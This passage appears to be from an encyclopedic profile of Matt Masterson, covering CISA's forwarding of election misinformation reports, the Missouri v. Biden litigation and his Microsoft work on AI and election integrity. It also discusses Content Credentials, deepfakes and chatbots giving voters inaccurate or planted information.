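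CISA called the practice "switchboarding". Judge Terry Doughty, of the federal district court in western Louisiana, described it at length in his *Missouri v. Biden Ruling* (2023). The Supreme Court later overturned the injunction that rested on his findings, which is a reason for caution, but much of his account comes from the sworn testimony of Brian Scully, who led CISA's team on false information. In 2020, at least six people took shifts forwarding reports. They kept a spreadsheet and asked the companies what action they had taken. They did not establish whether a post came from an American or a foreigner, and when they checked a claim they relied on the word of public officials. In spring 2022, Scully decided not to continue the practice in that year's elections.

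Reports also reached the companies through the Election Integrity Partnership, a group formed in July 2020 by the Observatory, the University of Washington, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the analytics company Graphika. The partnership opened 639 cases during the 2020 election, fewer than 1% of them about foreign interference. The companies acted on 35% of the links it flagged, labelling 21%, removing 13% and putting 1% behind a warning.

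### What is documented about Masterson

In September 2019, Masterson and Krebs met with Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and other federal agencies to discuss disinformation. While at CISA, Masterson was also in contact with the Election Integrity Partnership, and he and Scully questioned it about its statements on the election. The *Missouri v. Biden Ruling* lists him as a contributor to the 2022 report of the Virality Project, a similar Observatory-led effort on COVID-19 vaccines. None of these activities was a request to remove a post.

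His proposals in *Zero Trust* show more clearly what he wanted. He and his co-authors wrote that it "may not be appropriate or advisable" for government to dictate what speech platforms allow. But they also proposed a permanent version of the partnership's monitoring, and channels for election officials to report posts and learn what the companies had done about them.

The best-known evidence is a text exchange from February 2022, when Masterson worked for Microsoft. The Intercept's *Truth Cops* (2022) reported that he texted Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, that "Platforms have got to get comfortable with gov't" and that it was interesting "how hesitant they remain". Easterly wrote that she wanted the federal government to work with platforms to understand trends in false information, so that agencies could "prebunk/debunk as useful".

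The messages show that a former government official, then working at a technology company, wanted the industry to cooperate more closely with government. They do not mention removing a post or punishing a company. His complaint that platforms were hesitant is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the government controlled them, at least on the kind of cooperation he had in mind.

### The critics' case

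Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued the Biden administration in May 2022. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that federal officials had turned private companies into censors. Officials had threatened to remove the companies' legal protections, including Section 230, the law that shields them from most lawsuits over what users post. The plaintiffs argued that, given those threats, a request could put pressure on a company even if it contained no threat itself. The American Conservative similarly argued that companies find the government's "advice" difficult to ignore because the government can tax and regulate them, and it cited Masterson's text to Easterly as a sign of overly close relations.

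The critics also objected that people moved between CISA, Stanford and the companies. Alex Zaheer, one of Masterson's co-authors, was a CISA intern while working for the Observatory in 2020, and reported posts on behalf of both. Masterson went from CISA to Stanford and then to Microsoft. Two leaders of the Observatory later advised CISA. The plaintiffs alleged that the partnership existed to do what the First Amendment barred CISA from doing. Renée DiResta, one of the two Observatory leaders, had acknowledged that direct government monitoring would raise "very real First Amendment questions".

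Some of the reported speech was political opinion. Zaheer forwarded one post because its author had claimed that "mail-in voting is insecure", a view that people can reasonably debate. All 21 accounts on the partnership's list of the most prominent repeat spreaders of false claims on Twitter were associated with the political right.

### The defenders' reply

CISA's defenders reply that the agency made requests that the companies were free to refuse. Its messages to platforms came with a notice that responding was voluntary and that CISA would not reward or punish them for their decision. The companies took no action on 65% of the links that the partnership flagged. Twitter told The Intercept that it evaluated content independently. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Getting the Facts Straight*, Yoel Roth, who led Twitter's site integrity work in 2020, disputed the claim that government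 pressure was behind his decisions. Roth has an interest in defending those decisions, and he notes that a court can find coercion even if the company denies giving in.

The government's lawyers argued that officials may try to persuade companies, and that the Constitution forbids only coercion or encouragement so strong that the decision becomes the government's own. In a similar case, a federal appeals court had found that a California agency did neither when it flagged a post to Twitter. The dates also weaken the claim that threats by Biden officials explain CISA's work on the 2020 election. Switchboarding began in 2018, and Masterson worked at CISA only while Trump was president.

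Defenders see the movement of staff as ordinary in a field with few specialists. County clerks had no time to monitor social media, and private researchers have their own right to study and report posts. The list of repeat spreaders may lean right because the losing Republican candidate led the campaign to discredit the 2020 election result.

The critics' best point is about the overlapping jobs, which made it hard to tell whether a report came from the government or from Stanford. The evidence that CISA coerced anyone is much weaker. Even Doughty, who sided with the plaintiffs, attributed coercion to the White House and the Surgeon General's office but accused CISA only of "significant encouragement".

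The allegations against Masterson himself did not succeed in court. The *Third Amended Complaint* named him as a defendant in his official capacity more than two years after he left the government. Doughty, who at one point called him "Sanderson", left him off the list of CISA defendants.

### Murthy v. Missouri

On 4 July 2023 Doughty ordered much of the government to stop pressing social media companies to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit appeals court paused the order ten days later, according to Law360's *Missouri et al v. Biden et al*. The appeals court then narrowed the order and removed CISA from it, but restored the agency in a revised opinion in October, *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023). The Supreme Court put the whole order on hold that month.

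On 26 June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. According to the U.S. Supreme Court (2024), they had to show that a particular official had pressured a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed a particular plaintiff's posts on it. They mostly could not show this. Platforms had begun to restrict the plaintiffs' posts about COVID-19 before the contacts they complained of. Because the plaintiffs sought an order against future conduct, they also had to show that they were likely to suffer such harm again.

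The Court did not decide whether the contacts were lawful, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be clearly wrong. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, would have ruled for one of the plaintiffs, but he focused on the White House's pressure on Facebook.

### What followed

The critics gained through politics much of what they had failed to win at the Supreme Court. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered federal officials not to take part in unconstitutional censorship. The next month, CISA put on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. A Senate Commerce Committee report calls CISA under Biden an "unaccountable censorship agency". It recommends laws to make agencies' contacts with companies public and limit officials' influence on decisions about protected speech.

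By May 2026 the administration had settled the Missouri lawsuit, agreeing to bar three federal agencies from interfering with social media companies' content moderation, Law360 reported. The government largely agreed with the plaintiffs by then, and the settlement is not a ruling on what CISA did in 2018 or 2020.

The Observatory had given up its election work before any of this. It had faced a congressional subpoena and several lawsuits, including one by two of the Missouri plaintiffs. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, left in 2023, and Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract in 2024. News reports described the Observatory as being dismantled. Stanford denied giving in to outside pressure, said the founding grants were running out, and continued the child safety work. The Election Integrity Partnership announced it would not work on the 2024 election or later ones.

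## Microsoft: generative AI and election information since 2022

After his year at Stanford, Masterson joined Microsoft as director of information integrity. Foundation for Freedom Online's *How a Microsoft Hire Helped Create DHS’s ‘Disinformation Governance Board’* (2024) puts his hiring in January 2022. The group is hostile to Masterson and calls him "a deep state alumni", but the date is plausible because he was already at Microsoft when he texted Easterly that February. He still had the title in September 2023, according to the Online News Association's *Matt Masterson*.

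He worked in Democracy Forward, a programme that helped protect elections, political parties, campaigns and non-profits from cyberattacks. According to Aspen Digital's *Ginny Badanes*, the team also led Microsoft's work on influence operations, media literacy and the distribution of news.

Microsoft's *Tech for Society* lists four principles that guide the company's work on information integrity. Microsoft promises to respect freedom of expression, prioritize content that counters foreign influence operations, not knowingly profit from such operations, and work to stop its products from amplifying them. The principles set no rule for domestic disinformation, which Masterson had considered the greater risk in 2021.

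By September 2025 his title was senior director, elections and societal resilience, according to the Caltech Election Integrity Project's *A Conversation with Microsoft's Matt Masterson* (2025). It is unclear whether he still held that post in late 2026. Democracy Forward has since become Tech for Society, which also covers journalism, criminal justice and responsible business. In *Tech and Democracy*, a 2026 interview for the podcast Observations, Dave Leichtman, Microsoft's senior director of global elections, said the societal resilience team had about seven people and only he worked solely on elections.

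### The 2023 Senate statement

The fullest record of Masterson's views on AI is *Protecting Elections and Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of AI* (Masterson, 2023), a written statement dated 8 November 2023. He submitted it to the AI Insight Forum on elections, one of a series of closed meetings at which senators heard from companies and researchers. In it, he made three main claims about generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request.

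He wrote that people have altered photos and videos for as long as both have existed, but that a forger no longer needed Photoshop skills or a computer science degree. He also warned that chatbots could misinform voters without anyone intending it, because some did not draw on recent information. He argued that AI also helps defenders. Microsoft had used it to detect and block malware that Russia deployed against a Ukrainian shipping company, he said, and it could help election offices in the same way. He acknowledged only briefly that attackers might use AI to write better phishing emails or malware.

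Masterson was speaking for Microsoft, which sold some of the products he recommended, including discounted Microsoft 365 subscriptions for campaigns and an AI security assistant. He also asked less of his own industry than he had of others. At Stanford, he had wanted Congress to require election offices and their suppliers to report cyber incidents. In 2023, he wrote that companies offering AI image generators had "an obligation" to be open about where the images came from, but he did not ask Congress to make this a legal requirement.

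### How Content Credentials work

His first remedy was to let campaigns prove which photos and videos were theirs. He recommended Content Credentials, the C2PA standard that Microsoft had developed with Adobe, Truepic, Arm and other companies. The process has four steps:

1. The campaign's software records who made the image or video, when and how, including any use of AI.
2. The software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
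3. It signs the record and the hash with the campaign's private digital key. A certificate links that key to the campaign.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and checks that a trusted organisation issued the certificate.

If everything matches, the viewer knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the content is true, because a campaign can also sign a misleading video.

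Credentials are much less useful for judging media that lack them. Most genuine photos and videos have none. Forgers can choose software that doesn't attach them, a screenshot removes them, and many social media platforms have stripped this kind of data from uploaded files. Masterson wrote that credentials would let campaigns claim what is authentic, "thereby enabling consumers to reject that which is not", but voters would be wrong to reject a recording just because it lacks a campaign's signature. A bystander's genuine recording of a candidate's embarrassing remark would lack one too.

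Masterson called the standard a "digital watermark", which conflates two techniques. Credentials are data attached to a file, whereas a watermark is a signal hidden in the image or sound itself, so it is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes using both.

Microsoft attached credentials to every picture from its Bing Image Creator. This helps when someone shares one of those pictures without realising that AI made it, but anyone who wants to deceive voters can use a different generator.

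### Recourse for impersonated candidates

Masterson devoted one sentence to the legal remedy, writing that candidates should have recourse when someone maliciously uses AI to fake or manipulate their likeness to deceive the public during a campaign. He did not say whom a candidate could sue or what a court could order.

Microsoft had been more specific the day before, when it endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. That Senate bill would have let federal candidates seek damages and a court order against people who knowingly spread deceptive AI-made audio or video of them. It did not pass in that Congress. State laws have faced First Amendment challenges. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, finding that it probably restricted too much protected speech.

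Masterson's test would be hard to apply to an advertisement from March 2026. Daniel Dale of CNN reported that the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released a lifelike fake of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, speaking to the camera for more than a minute. The words came from Talarico's own posts, according to PolitiFact (2026), but he had never recorded himself reading them. A court would have to decide whether real words in a fake performance deceive the public.

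Microsoft also tries to prevent such fakes. Leichtman told Observations that the company gets lists of candidates from electoral commissions and stops its systems from generating images of them during the election period. The block covers only Microsoft's own tools. Outside the election period, the company allows fakes of public figures for satire and other free speech.

### Foreign operations and account security

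Masterson wanted companies and governments to identify foreign influence operations and tell voters about them. His example was Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when governments declassified intelligence to expose Russia's plans and the stories it was using to justify them. He wrote that this had "limited the scope and impact" of Russia's information operations, but gave no measurement to support the claim. The approach resembles the advance warnings he had proposed at Stanford.

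Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center uses AI to help its analysts find state-backed media and accounts. Two weeks before the 2024 presidential election, the centre reported that Russia, Iran and China were stepping up their efforts to influence it.

To protect against hacking, Masterson recommended AccountGuard, a Microsoft service for campaigns, election authorities and other likely targets. Microsoft warns members when a hacker working for a foreign state attacks their accounts. It also offers them free security keys, small devices that users need to log in, so a stolen password alone is not enough. According to Microsoft's *Navigating campaigns in the era of AI*, the service is free for Microsoft 365 customers, so an organisation needs a subscription to use it.

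Account security is unglamorous but probably one of the more useful parts of the programme. Leichtman said that phishing emails were still the most common way for attackers to get in, and that their targets had shifted from campaigns in 2016 to think tanks and non-profits in 2020, and then to personal accounts and less protected groups. He estimated that three-quarters of US election offices used Microsoft for email or cloud services. When the interviewer asked whether it was risky for so many offices to depend on the same technology, he answered "absolutely". He also acknowledged that Microsoft had its own motive, since a breach would look bad for the company as well as its customers.

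Election offices also need help with AI. In slides for the secretaries of state's summer 2025 conference, Masterson and his colleague Ethan Chumley advised offices to write an AI policy that sets out their principles and then the uses it covers (Microsoft, 2025). Many offices will struggle to find the staff for this. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) reported that officials still needed more money, expertise and coordination with AI companies.

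### The 2024 accord and that year's fakes

On 16 February 2024, Microsoft announced that it had joined an accord on election deepfakes. Twenty technology companies signed it at the Munich Security Conference, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X. They agreed to develop ways to label and detect deceptive AI-made images, audio and video about elections, to respond to such material on their platforms and to publish their policies on it. The accord was voluntary and carried no penalties. It did not ban deepfakes or cover chatbots' written answers to voters, which Masterson had described as a risk three months earlier.

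In April Microsoft expanded its Content Integrity tools, which let campaigns and newsrooms attach Content Credentials to their media and let the public check them. In May it launched a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund with OpenAI to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI. Senior executives signed Microsoft's posts on the accord and the tools. Masterson's part in them is unclear.

By then the best-known AI fake of the campaign had appeared. In January 2024 a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The accord covered audio, but Masterson's statement had discussed only photos and videos, and someone answering a phone cannot check Content Credentials.

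Deepfakes did much less damage in 2024 than many people had feared. Leichtman said the predicted disaster "just didn't pan out that way", and thought voters had seen national politicians so often that they noticed when something was wrong. He offered no data for this explanation, and it wouldn't apply to a fake of somebody voters had never seen.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate speeches. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar material would have cost without AI and concluded that it would usually have been cheap as well.

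Their finding weakens Masterson's first claim. AI did make realistic fakes easier to produce, as he said, but people who wanted to mislead voters could already do so cheaply with a false caption or misleading edit. Kapoor and Narayanan could count only the cases that journalists found, so they can't rule out successful fakes that nobody noticed.

### Chatbots as a source of voting information

Masterson's second claim has held up better. His remedy was "grounding", in which the chatbot searches the web and bases its answer on the results instead of relying only on its training. He wrote that this let voters see where an answer came from and open the source themselves. He said Microsoft was committed to making the state's election website the first site voters reached through its search engine, Bing.

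In December 2023 two European research groups, AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, published tests of Bing Chat, which Microsoft had just renamed Copilot. They had asked the chatbot about that autumn's elections in Switzerland and two German states, and about a third of its answers contained factual errors. A chatbot that searches the web, as Bing Chat did, can still use an outdated page or misread an accurate one.

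CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious mistakes of earlier models, but still leave out details that state and local sources provide. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Incomplete answers matter because, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out, voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. A voter who is told the right polling place but not the identification rule may still be unable to vote.

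Researchers have also tested whether chatbots send people to official websites, as Masterson said Bing would. The States United Democracy Center (2026), which did not test Copilot, examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that they directed voters to state election sites less than half the time.

Copilot was one of seven products in a much larger analysis. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reviewed 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races. The products gave inaccurate and outdated information about voting and candidates. Accuracy differed substantially between products, and there were significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish.

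Microsoft's plans for the 2026 midterms relied on better information from election officials. Leichtman said Microsoft had an agreement with the National Association of State Election Directors, on whose board Masterson once sat, to help its products answer questions about where, when and how to vote. OpenAI made a similar arrangement with Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles voting information with state and local officials. On 15 September, Ginny Badanes, who runs Tech for Society, published Microsoft's midterm safeguards. The company acknowledged that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context".

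### The Talarico video

Five weeks later, Copilot repeated a false accusation that had been online for less than a day. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video of a man claiming to be a former student of Talarico and accusing him of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated. The real man whose name the video used said he was not the person shown, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

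The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI Overview above Google's search results all repeated the false claim. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US intelligence office that tracks foreign influence, described the test in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* and argued that the chatbots had given Russian propaganda "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

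Masterson's 2023 statement treated deliberate deception and accidental chatbot errors as separate risks. In this case, deception led to the errors. Russian operatives planted a lie and the chatbots repeated it, though no one at Microsoft or Google intended this. Brandt thought Storm-1516 might not have been targeting chatbots.

Most of the remedies in his statement would have done little to stop it. The video didn't imitate Talarico, so a block on generating candidates' faces would not have applied even if the forgers had used Microsoft's tools. Signing all the Talarico campaign's own videos would not have shown that this one was false. A lawsuit is unlikely to deter a group linked to the Russian state. Researchers did expose the operation quickly, which probably limited how long the lie spread unchallenged, but hundreds of thousands of people had already seen the video.

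Grounding was the remedy most relevant to the chatbots' mistake, but it works badly when a claim is new. For the first few hours, a search may find the accusation but no reliable report that contradicts it, a gap researchers call a data void. Links to sources don't solve the problem either. Google's AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the accusation, and a voter would have had to open them to find out. Brandt's more practical suggestion is that chatbots warn users when they have found little reliable information, as many search engines already do.

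NewsGuard's test showed that the chatbots would repeat the claim when asked about it. It did not measure how many voters asked or whether the answers changed any votes. Neither Microsoft nor Google responded to NewsGuard's requests for comment.
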